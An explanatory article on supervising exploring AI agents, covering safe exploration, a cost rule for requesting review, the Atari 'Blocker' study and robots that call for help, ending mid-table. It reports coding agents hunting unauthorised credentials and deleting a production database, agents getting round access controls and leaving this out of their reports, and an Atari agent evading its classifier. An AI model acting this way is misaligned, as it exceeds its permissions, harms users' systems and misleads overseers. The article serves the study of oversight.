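# Supervising an AI agent that explores: which actions are risky, and when it should wait for human review

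## Why an exploring agent is hard to supervise

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions and carries them out. It may steer a robot, play a game or run commands on someone's computer. Most agents eventually meet a situation their designers did not foresee, and then they can only find out what works by trying something. Researchers call this exploration. An agent takes an exploratory action to learn something or find a way forward, without yet knowing the consequences well. Most such actions do no harm, but some break things, and a few are irreversible, meaning that nobody can practically undo their effects. The obvious safeguard is a reviewer, either a person or a second model, that approves or blocks each action before it runs. But an agent can easily propose more actions than any person has time to read, so somebody, usually the agent itself, has to decide which ones need review.

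### Why a learner has to try things

Exploration is an idea from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent can exploit, by taking the action that looks best so far, or explore, by taking one whose value is uncertain. An agent that only exploits may keep repeating a mediocre action and never find a better one. In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) give the example of a situation in which one action is right and the alternatives lead somewhere bad. An agent without prior knowledge has no grounds for preferring the right action until it has tried the others and compared the outcomes. It therefore has to make mistakes to learn which actions are wrong, and it has to return to the same situation often enough to make the comparison.

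The simplest exploration method is epsilon-greedy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as picking a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon) and the best-known action the rest of the time. The agent makes the random choice without considering what the action does. If ε is 0.05 and one of ten available actions wrecks the machine, random choice alone will select that action about once every 200 steps. That is tolerable in a video game, but the same text points out that a real drone cannot crash thousands of times.

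R-max explores through optimism rather than chance. The agent keeps a table of where each action leads and what reward it gives. At the start, the table assumes that every action leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward. The agent follows the best plan according to this table, so it tends to head for actions it hasn't tried. Once it has tried an action in a given state a set number of times, it replaces the assumption with what it has observed. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that this very probably yields near-optimal reward, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But R-max is a very poor choice for an agent that can break things, because the table gives a ruinous action the same top rating as every other untested action, and one trial is not enough to change that rating.

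The proof does not conflict with this. Brafman and Tennenholtz write that their results are mainly interesting for worlds in which every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is final. A robot helicopter, the example in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), is not in such a world because it cannot recover on its own after a crash. The paper would let the helicopter explore only in ways that keep a chosen probability of landing safely whenever the experimenters decide to stop. This restriction is sensible, but the paper proves that writing down the full set of such safe policies is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems.

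### The problem as stated in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The paper notes that exploration methods such as epsilon-greedy and R-max do nothing to avoid dangerous actions like this, and that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because an agent that coherently pursues a bad plan over many steps may do more harm than one that moves at random.

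Designers often avoid the problem by hard-coding responses to known dangers. For instance, a helicopter that comes too close to the ground can switch to a fixed routine that gains altitude. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. Amodei and colleagues doubted that it would work for an agent running a power grid, where there are many possible failures and nobody knows them all.

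The paper gives two reasons why having a person check the doubtful actions is not enough on its own. The agent may need to take too many exploratory actions for people to check, or take them too fast for people to judge. The agent therefore has to be good at judging which exploratory actions are "genuinely risky" and which it can safely take alone. It also needs something suitably safe to do while it waits for an answer. A helicopter, for example, cannot stop in mid-air by doing nothing, so it needs a fallback action that its designers take to be safe, such as hovering.

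The first job, sorting exploratory actions by how bad their consequences might be, is the harder one. It is nearly circular, because exploration consists of actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well. It is not hopeless, because recognising danger often takes much less knowledge than predicting an outcome. In the paper's example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer. The paper did not test how far such rough knowledge helps an agent in an unfamiliar place.

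Asking a person is only one of the ways the paper lists to make exploration safer. An agent can learn from expert demonstrations, which reduces how much it has to try for itself. It can make its mistakes in simulation, although it will probably still need some real-world exploration because simulators leave things out. In bounded exploration, the agent explores freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable, as a quadcopter can when it is high enough for someone to rescue it. With a trusted rescue policy, the agent may try anything from which that policy could still recover, such as a dive it could pull out of in time. The paper also mentions changing what the agent optimises, so that rare disasters count for more than they do in an average. Each of these methods depends on something that must already be available, such as good demonstrations, a faithful simulator or a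 known safe region.

### Exploration without learning

The agents of 2016 explored because they were learning. Most agents people now supervise are language models with tools that let them run code, call outside services or send messages. They explore in a plainer sense, for example by running a command to see what it returns, trying a second password when the first fails, or probing a system to find out what is on it.

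An agent can explore without learning. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "interaction-level exploration", in which the agent varies its actions and gathers observations, from "model-level adaptation", in which it gets better at predicting its environment. During a task, a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay fixed, and only the text it is working from grows. The paper concludes that such agents should not be called curious. For supervisors, exploration is still a risk in ordinary use, long after training has ended. If an agent deletes a file while looking for a way forward, the file is gone whether or not the agent learns from it.

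Forbidding exploration would not help much either. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that language-model agents often fail in unfamiliar environments because they act on prior knowledge before learning enough about their surroundings. It proposes giving agents a budget of interactions for exploring before they start the task.

Exploration can lead an agent to take risky actions, even when nobody is attacking it. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which agents were given simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching a web page, and met harmless errors: a missing file, a nonexistent page or a lack of permission. In 1,297 of 2,000 such runs (64.9%), the agent did something the researchers rated as medium or high in severity, such as searching parts of the system unrelated to the task or getting round access controls. The agents did not mention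 about half of these behaviours in their final reports to the user. In 406 successful runs without errors, graded the same way, the researchers found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity.

Errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs that went wrong were longer on average than those that did not. Jha and colleagues interpret this as a link between exploration and unsafe behaviour. It is only a correlation, and may partly arise because a run with more steps has more chances to include a bad one. But one of their trial runs shows how exploration can lead to trouble. An agent looked for a text file that did not exist on a researcher's website. It wrote a script to guess similar addresses, tried search engines and a web archive, found the researcher's public code repositories and read every text file in them. One of those files was a well-known set of safety test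 questions, including requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university administration and campus security. It is hard to say which step a reviewer should have stopped, because reading a public text file is normally harmless.

A more familiar hazard is that an agent will look for credentials it wasn't given. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic was concerned that those tokens might belong to a different job. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* relays a founder's account of a similar search in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to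 the founder, a coding agent on a routine task hit a credential mismatch, looked through unrelated files, found a token with broad permissions and used it to delete the production database and its backups.

Nine seconds is too short for anyone to step in. So is just over 100 seconds, the time an agent took to delete 48,000 files in a case Fadilpašić (2026) reported in September in *'I broke something'*. Unlike the helicopter, a coding agent can usually wait safely before it runs a command. But it can't rely on a person to watch and intervene, so the check has to come before the action, and the number of actions to check then becomes the problem.

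Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that about 0.8% of 998,481 sampled actions by agents built on the company's models appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the actions. A person who checked everything would read around 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one. People seem to check less as the work gets harder. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who tend to allow more independence, may bring the harder tasks.

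### When asking is worth it

Making some actions safe by construction can reduce how often an agent has to ask for permission. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which software, rather than the agent's judgement, enforces limits on files, network and commands. It descends from bounded exploration. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the sandbox for Codex, the company's coding agent, determines where the agent can write, whether it can reach the network and which locations stay protected. But useful work often needs actions that the sandbox blocks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) objects that a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes to wait for permission to fetch a web page.

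Whoever reviews an exploring agent's actions can make two kinds of error. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions the reviewer blocks. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer blocks, or one minus the false-negative rate. Because the two error rates have different denominators, most blocked actions can be harmless even when the false-positive rate is low, if danger is rare. For example, if ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a reviewer with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-positive rate blocks nine dangerous actions and about a hundred harmless ones.

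When should an agent ask at all? The following rule is a made-up illustration, not a published result. Let p be the chance that an action does harm, L the size of the harm, c the cost of asking and q the reviewer's catch rate. If the agent acts without asking, the expected cost is pL. If it asks, it pays c for certain, and the reviewer still misses a share 1 − q of the harmful actions, so the expected cost is c + (1 − q)pL. Asking is the cheaper choice when

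c + (1 − q)pL < pL, which simplifies to qpL > c.

Put in words, a question is worth asking when the harm that the reviewer prevents, on average, exceeds the trouble of asking.

Suppose a command has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, and repair would take 10,000 minutes, or about four working weeks. Asking a reviewer takes one minute, and the reviewer catches nine dangerous actions in ten. If the agent acts without asking, the expected repair time is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 minutes. If it asks, the expected total is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 minutes, so it should ask. With the same repair time, question time and catch rate, it should ask whenever the chance of the command going wrong is above roughly one in 9,000.

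Suppose the agent takes a thousand actions, ten of them like that one and the other 990 with a one-in-a-million chance of the same damage. Reviewing the ten takes 10 minutes and prevents about 90 minutes of expected repair. Reviewing the other 990 takes 990 minutes and prevents about nine. The value of review therefore depends almost entirely on telling the ten from the 990, which is the judgement that Amodei and colleagues said the agent would need. It also depends on the reviewer. If q fell to 0.1, reviewing even the risky actions would only break even. How close people come to 0.9 when they review a coding agent's commands has to be measured.

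The rule leaves out false positives. If a wrongly blocked action wastes B minutes and the false-positive rate is f, the right-hand side grows from c to c + (1 − p)fB. With f = 0.05 and B = 30, it rises from 1 minute to about 2.5, still below the risky command's 9.

Comparisons of this kind are older than language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described a scheduling assistant that estimated the probability that a user wanted help with an email, then chose between helping, asking and doing nothing according to expected value. The harm from a wrong guess was an unwanted calendar window. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a model closer to this case, which weighs the cost of reviewing an action against the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed. In its simplest form, the model prescribes reviewing everything if the expected harm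 is larger and nothing if the cost is larger. When errors in unreviewed actions feed into later ones, however, it can be best to review only some actions. In the paper's worked example, the harm per action is only a third of the cost of review, so the simple comparison would prescribe no review, yet the best policy reviews about a fifth of all actions. The rule qpL > c considers each action by itself, so an agent that follows it will ask for review too rarely where mistakes build on one another.

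The value of c is not fixed either. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who answers at most one question at a time. Every question delays the others, so ranking the agents by looking at each one separately does not give the best order. An agent can be better off asking early if it can work on parts of the task that do not depend on the answer. For office work, this partly solves the waiting problem of 2016. The agent may also search existing records for what it needs and withdraw the question if it finds it. The model assumes that such a search uses only time and computing, but searching can also lead to harm, as it did with the PocketOS agent.

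A deeper difficulty is that an exploring agent does not know p. Wang and colleagues assume that agents know the probabilities in their model, or have estimates of them, and leave the other case to future research. In the worked example, an agent that puts p at one in 10,000 when it is really one in 1,000 gets qpL = 0.9, decides not to ask, and loses an average of 10 minutes instead of 2. Such underestimates are easy to make. Anthropic lists honest mistakes about blast radius, meaning how much an action could affect if it went wrong, among the causes of dangerous actions. In these cases, the agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. It sees no reason to ask, and applying the rule to its estimate gives the same result.

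The rule also fails when the harm is irreparable, because no number of repair minutes can then be entered for L. Setting L to infinity does not help, since with any reviewer whose catch rate is below 100%, the expected loss is infinite whether or not the agent asks. If L is instead set to a very large number, the agent has to ask about nearly everything, which again produces more questions than anyone has time to answer. Guarantees against irreparable harm need a different basis, such as a mentor, a supervisor who shows on request what they would do in the agent's place.

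## People blocking an Atari agent's dangerous moves, and a model trained to replace them

The most direct protection against irreparable harm is a person who can block any of the agent's actions before it takes effect. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this with agents that were learning to play Atari video games. They also tried replacing the person with a trained model after a few hours, because an agent at that time could need 100 million frames to learn a game, too many for a person to watch. The agents and games were simple by current standards, but they measured how such a model fails and how much human time it takes to train one.

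### How the scheme works

The agents were model-free, meaning that they did not predict where an action would lead and learned only from the rewards they received. Such an agent can learn that an action is terrible only by trying it or something similar. Saunders and colleagues wanted to prevent even one catastrophic action. They counted an action as catastrophic if the person watching considered it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For an agent learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian would be catastrophic, but driving too slowly would not.

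At each step, the person sees the game state, s, and the agent's proposed action, a. The person lets acceptable actions through and replaces a catastrophic one with a safe action, a*. For a blocked action, the agent receives a penalty, r*, instead of the usual reward, which teaches it to propose fewer such actions. The software stores each pair (s, a) with a label recording whether the person blocked the action.

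These labels are then used to train the Blocker, a small neural network that imitates the person's decisions. It takes the screen image and the proposed action as input and classifies whether to block the action. Unlike the language models that review coding agents today, it is trained only on these labels. Once it does well on examples held back from training, it replaces the person and reviews every action without further training.

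The Blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks those above a threshold. The researchers cared far more about false negatives than false positives, so they chose the threshold to try to catch every catastrophe. They suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game. In a made-up example where every dangerous action in the labelled data scores at least 0.3, a threshold of 0.2 catches them all. But it would miss a new kind of dangerous action that scores 0.1, and no one could tell from the labelled data that such actions exist.

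Blocking an action also requires a fallback action. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the Blocker always substituted "up". In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until the Blocker accepted its choice. The Blocker never blocked the action it rated least dangerous, so that the agent always had something it could do. If every available action were deadly, one of them would still go through.

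### Three games with invented catastrophes

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the barriers that protect the agent. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, it was the bird dying on Level 1.

Saunders and colleagues chose only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which the agent can still avert by changing course at the last moment. For example, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can still move up. Losing a point in Pong is not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier, and by the time the loss is visible, often no move can prevent it. With locally avoidable catastrophes, the reviewer only has to recognise imminent danger and needs no skill at the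 game.

Two authors watched the agent play, with the game slowed down for them. Human oversight lasted about 4.5 hours. The researchers then paused the game to train the Blocker, and let the agent play at full speed under the Blocker's oversight for another 12 to 24 hours.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents trained under the scheme caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The goal was zero catastrophes, but in Road Runner the scheme only reduced the death rate fifty-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. At the lower rate, a million frames would still include about 100 deaths.

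The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on. The researchers tested it with agents that had other network designs, an agent with a different learning algorithm, and one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe. The last agent was a hard test, although the rule concerned only the paddle's height.

### Why a penalty was not enough

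A simpler safeguard would be to penalise catastrophes without blocking them. Saunders and colleagues trained agents this way for comparison, after an initial period in which a person blocked everything dangerous. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than anything the agent could gain in a whole episode, so that no reward could make up for a catastrophe. The algorithm for Space Invaders reduced all rewards to plus or minus one, which ruled out such a large penalty. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games.

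The researchers traced this, in Pong, to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. The term covers any such loss, not just forgetting about catastrophes. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues had explained how it affects an agent in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). Once the agent has learned to avoid a disaster, its new experience no longer contains any. Many agents train on a store of recent experience, and when the old disasters drop out of the store, nothing keeps the network's estimate of the dangerous action's value low. The estimate drifts until the agent tries the action again, takes the penalty and relearns to avoid it. Keeping all past experience only delays this, because the disasters become an ever smaller share of it. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem either,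 since the agent forgets the penalty too.

Saunders and colleagues tested the explanation on an agent that had been learning Pong behind the Blocker, by counting how often it still proposed a catastrophic action. They varied whether the agent was still learning, and whether it drew its actions at random from its own probabilities or always took the most probable one. The figures are proposed catastrophes per episode:

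| | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Draws actions at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always takes the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choices increased the bad proposals while it was still learning, which suggests that random choice was not their main source. Switching off learning reduced them with or without the randomness. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. A safety test on one day would therefore be weak evidence of how safely the same agent would act after more training.

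The Blocker does not have this problem because it is no longer being trained. Lipton and colleagues had proposed a similar safeguard, a separate "fear model" that estimates the chance of disaster within a set number of steps and lowers the agent's reward accordingly. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states and never discards the dangerous ones. But it learns from disasters that have already happened, so it can't prevent the first one, whereas a person watching the agent can.

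Forgetting remains a problem in much larger models. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, collected the successful answers a language model had produced during reinforcement learning, then trained fresh copies of the original model on those answers, either in the order they were produced or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. In the worst case, a coding test, the copy finished an average of 12.4 percentage points below its own earlier best on each problem, compared with 4.3 for shuffled answers. Mixing old successes back into the training reduced the forgetting. These models lost skills rather than prohibitions, so the result is only indirect evidence about safety, but the mechanism is closely related because the learner's changing behaviour determines what it trains on next.

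### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, the agent could score more points by dying at the right time, because it then replayed part of Level 1 instead of moving on to Level 2, which it was slow to master. The Blocker therefore had to prevent deaths that raised the agent's score.

The first version of the Blocker appeared to manage this. Deaths were rare early in training, apart from a few spikes, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker was still preventing the usual way of dying, but the agent had found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. That part of the screen looks different, which is presumably why the Blocker failed there.

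This is called distribution shift, which means that the inputs a classifier meets in use differ from those it trained on. The person had labelled about 20,000 frames, all from the early stages of the agent's training. As the agent improved, it reached positions a beginner rarely or never reaches. Testing the Blocker on held-back examples could not reveal the problem, because those examples came from the same early stages. The agent got past the Blocker without needing to understand it. It explored at random until it found a way of dying that the Blocker failed to stop, and the extra points reinforced that behaviour, so the agent repeated it. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a classifier to give the wrong answer.

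Unfamiliar positions can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames and retrained the Blocker, and the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They do not mention adding any new frames, so the Blocker's failures came partly from copying the person's labeling mistakes. The fifty-fold improvement reported for Road Runner therefore comes from the corrected Blocker. The researchers knew it needed correcting only because they had seen the agent die, which would be too late in a setting where the deaths are real.

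### The cost in human hours

The scheme saves human time only if the Blocker can learn from a manageable number of labels. Saunders and colleagues estimated the time C that a person must spend as

C = t_human × N_all,

where t_human is the time a person needs to judge one observation and N_all is the number of observations to judge. The Blocker needs enough examples of catastrophes in particular, and these are rare. If N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples it needs, and ρ (rho) is the number of observations the person sees for each of them, then

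C = t_human × ρ × N_cat.

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was catastrophic. To train the replacement model, 120 catastrophic examples were enough, so the person had to spend 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 15,900 seconds (roughly 4.4 hours).

This took little human time because a fresh agent often enters the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone, having practised in a similar game, the time would have been 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days around the clock, or 333 eight-hour shifts, to teach the Blocker to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen. The Blocker takes more human time to train when the agent is better behaved, because the agent provides fewer examples of what to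 block. For the same reason, an agent that learns faster doesn't necessarily save human time.

Human oversight would take longer in games whose dangers are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a large set of rooms, and walking off a ledge could be defined as a catastrophe. Agents of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and a person would have to watch until they did. Saunders and colleagues estimate that this would take a year or more. Even at 0.1 seconds per frame, which they regard as the limit of human speed, it would take almost 350 eight-hour days. At the 0.8 seconds per frame measured in Pong, it would take about two and a half years without a break.

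Blocking can keep the agent from producing the examples the model needs to learn from. The Space Invaders agent starts at the left of the screen. When the person stopped it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it had learned it would not be penalised. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the person could not label shots at them. The researchers estimated that waiting for those examples would take 70 hours. They avoided the wait by starting some episodes in the centre or at the right, which is easy in a game but may not be possible elsewhere.

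This sort of evasion can ruin the task if the agent has no other goal. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a lander whose supervisor stepped in whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. An agent can learn from an intervention that it should stop, but not what it should do instead. The Atari agents also had the game score to pursue, which gave them a reason to keep playing.

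The Blocker still saved a lot of time in the games where it worked. In the conference version of the study, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) compared 4 hours of labelling in Space Invaders with an estimated 125 hours to watch the entire training run. Those 4 hours covered 40,000 frames, and at that rate the 5 million training frames would take 500 hours. But the agent chose an action only every fourth frame, so 125 hours would be right if a person had to judge only those frames.

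The original paper suggests several ways to reduce the human labour required. Agents could seek out catastrophes early, while a person is watching, which lowers ρ. Classifiers could learn from fewer examples, perhaps with explanations of why an action was catastrophic. The person could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations and return when it approaches something new, an idea developed since in work on robots that choose when to ask for help. But whatever decides when to call the person must itself recognise every new danger, or at least every new situation.

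### Agents that look ahead

Finally, the paper suggested using model-based agents, which learn to predict the consequences of actions. An agent with a good enough model might avoid a catastrophe it has never caused, just as chemists know to avoid certain substances even if nobody has ever been exposed to them.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) combined a predictive model with a Blocker trained on up to 1,000 human-supervised steps. The agent first planned with the model, then switched to model-free learning. In a world of 16 squares, it caused 7 catastrophes during training, while a model-free agent that also had a Blocker caused 54. In a second small world, where the agent had to keep out of the water around an island, it caused 22 catastrophes and the model-free agent caused 157.

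Most of this improvement probably came from the agent rather than its reviewer. Across the four amounts of training data tested, the Blocker trained on data from the model-based agent had an average catch rate of 98%, compared with 98.5% for the other Blocker, although Prakash and colleagues write that the first had the higher average. Its advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms. After 2,000 labelled steps, every action it blocked was dangerous, compared with 78% for the other Blocker. The researchers accept that a Blocker may still miss dangers in states the agent has never met, but they hope that an agent which learns quickly will avoid bad states by itself when the Blocker fails.

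*Look Before You Leap*, a 2021 paper by Xu, Liu and colleagues (unrelated to the 2026 paper of that name on language-model agents), adds prediction to the review itself. Before each action, the system simulates the next several steps in a learned model, and a group of Blockers checks each step. If any step looks too dangerous, a planner searches for a safer action. This helps with catastrophes that can't be avoided by changing course at the last moment. In one test, a puck moving at full speed needed about 13 steps to stop, so a reviewer that looked only at the next move would act too late. An adapted version of the 2017 scheme worked when the puck could stop at once but failed when it could not. The new system had almost no catastrophes in either case.

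Labelling was also quick, at about 0.1 seconds per label and three to five hours per task, because the person only had to mark the obstacle itself as unsafe. Xu and colleagues kept ρ low by often starting the agent near the obstacle and by hiding the penalties that would have taught it to stay away. However, the method has a new weakness in that someone has to know roughly how far ahead the danger lies, because a system that looks 5 steps ahead cannot save a puck that needs 13 steps' warning.

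Another approach is to ask people about events that have not happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced a method in which a person judges imagined behaviour, and tested it with simulated feedback in simple two-dimensional worlds. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried it with real people in a three-dimensional arena where an agent collected apples and could fall off the edge. Contractors first explored the arena, trying not to fall, and a network trained on their recordings learned to generate video of what would follow any series of moves. People then rated generated clips, some of which showed dangerous behaviour. The finished agent collected two of the three apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the contractors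 caused most of the remaining falls.

When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, the agent was about as safe as before. This suggests that reviewers can help prevent a disaster without having seen one. Telling the contractors to rate closeness to the edge as bad was enough. But the recordings still had to cover the arena thoroughly. Making them took 160 person-hours and rating the clips took only 10, so most of the human work had shifted from judging the agent's actions to exploring on its behalf.

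### A reviewer that stops learning

Freezing the Blocker keeps it from forgetting, but also from learning about anything the agent does later. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *UniIntervene++* that fixed rules for intervention can stop suiting an agent as it improves. Their system, which decides when a robot arm needs help, keeps learning alongside the robot. Across five tasks, people controlled the arm 0.77% of the time, compared with 14.29% for the best earlier method on that measure. However, the system was learning to help the robot succeed, and a person remained ready to take over for safety. The system also regularly withdrew its help to see how well the robot managed alone, which is reasonable for a task like folding a towel but not where failure would cause irreparable harm.

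Looking back in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that a complete handover to the Blocker might be impossible in many domains. If some situations arise only late in training, either a person has to watch throughout or some mechanism has to detect the new situation and bring the person back. Saunders still saw promise in human review, because it is often easier to check whether an action is safe than to say which action is best. A person can make that check even in a situation nobody has labelled before, whereas the Blocker has only the person's past answers, which are reliable only for states similar to those the person judged. In Road Runner, the agent took 16 million frames to reach a state where those answers were not reliable.

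## Robots that decide when to call a person

The Blocker that replaced the human reviewer in the Atari experiments could not detect when the agent had reached a situation its training labels did not cover. For a person to return at such moments without watching the rest of the time, the agent has to detect them and ask for help. Robotics researchers have worked on this mainly to save labour, because someone who has to watch one robot continuously cannot supervise many. They call a system human-gated if the person decides when to take over, and robot-gated if the robot decides. Most robot-gated designs base the decision on an estimate of how unfamiliar the situation is, how likely the robot is to fail at its task, or both.

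### Asking in unfamiliar surroundings

Frye and Feige (2019) modelled the design in *PARENTING* loosely on how people raise children. They tested it in gridworlds, simple worlds made of squares. In one, the agent had to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water, where it would die.

Before each step, the agent looks at the four squares next to it and counts how often it has already asked for help in the same surroundings. If it has asked f times, it asks again with probability

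pᶠ,

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Where the agent has never asked before, it always asks, because p⁰ = 1. With p = 0.5, it asks half the time after one earlier question and one time in eight after three. With p = 0.99, it still asks about 90% of the time after ten.

The agent pauses and offers two candidate actions, and the "parent" picks one. The parent can also reply "either" if the two are equally good, or "neither" if both are unacceptably dangerous, and the agent must then propose again. The Blocker could not reject every option in this way. The agent trains its policy to predict the parent's choices, so it can learn that an action is bad without trying it.

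Frye and Feige trained agents from scratch 1,000 times with each of several methods. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent died about 2,300 times on average before it learned the best route. With p = 0.99, it died 0.6 times and asked 49 questions on average. In another version, the agent never asked before acting, and the parent only compared recordings of what it had already done. That agent died 47 times and needed 51 answers, so getting answers before acting prevented nearly all of those deaths with about the same number of questions.

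With p = 0.5, the agent asked 25 questions in advance and died 15 times, probably because its surroundings counted as familiar after a question or two, before its neural network had learned how to act there. The cautious version also had an easy test, because the parent was a program that always answered correctly and the four neighbouring squares showed everything that could kill the agent on its next step. Frye and Feige limit their method to settings where people already understand the dangers.

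### Calling for help within a budget

A robot can also fail in a place it knows well. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of placing an object on a shelf without disturbing the objects around it, which leaves little room for error even though the robot may have done it many times. The paper's robot therefore calls a person when a state is new to it or when it is likely to fail from there. It learns by imitating a person's demonstrations and corrections.

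To measure novelty, the researchers train five neural networks on different random samples of the person's actions. The networks tend to agree in states like those in the demonstrations and to disagree elsewhere. An action is a list of d numbers, such as how far to move in each direction. If v₁ is the variance of the first number across the five networks, v₂ that of the second, and so on, then

Novelty(s) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_d) / d.

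The second signal is

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action a in state s and then carries on alone. Strictly, Q is the expected value of γᵏ, where k is the number of steps to the goal, and a run that never gets there counts as zero. The researchers set γ (gamma) to 0.9999, so over the 175 steps allowed for one of their tasks the discount is under 2%. If the robot would succeed nine times in ten, its risk is about 0.1.

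The person takes over when either signal exceeds its threshold. To set the thresholds, the researchers choose the share of steps, α (alpha), on which the robot may call. With α = 0.01, they set the novelty threshold so that only 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed it, and they set the risk threshold the same way. Each signal has its own 1%, so together they can trigger calls on up to 2% of steps. In the first experiment, novelty triggered a switch on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

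This keeps the number of calls manageable, but the robot then decides by how unusual a state is relative to others rather than how harmful it could be. A robot with no dangerous states still calls about its most unusual 1%. If 10% of its states are dangerous, it handles most of them without calling. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be much lower at night, when fewer operators are available. The robot would then handle alone some situations that it would call about during the day, although they are no safer at night. A later method, *ASkDAgger*, can instead adjust its threshold to track either a minimum success rate or sensitivity, which corresponds to the catch rate.

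ThriftyDAgger applies a stricter test for returning control to the robot than for handing it to a person. The robot's risk must fall below the median of the states it has visited, not just below the top 1%, and the action it would have taken must be close to the person's. With a single threshold, a robot near the limit could switch back and forth every few steps.

Switching has a price of its own. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, an earlier design, point out that each intervention interrupts the person's other work and adds a delay whenever control changes hands. *ThriftyDAgger* writes the total burden as

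B = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of interventions, L the delay from switching to the person and back, and I the number of actions the person takes each time. When L is large, a few long interventions cost less than many short ones.

### One person and three robots

In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. Every method started from 30 demonstrations, and the interactive ones also had 10,000 steps of training with a person available. In SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, the robot calls the person when it predicts that its action would differ too much from theirs. In HG-DAgger, the person watches the robot and decides when to step in.

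| Method | Interventions per successful training attempt | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
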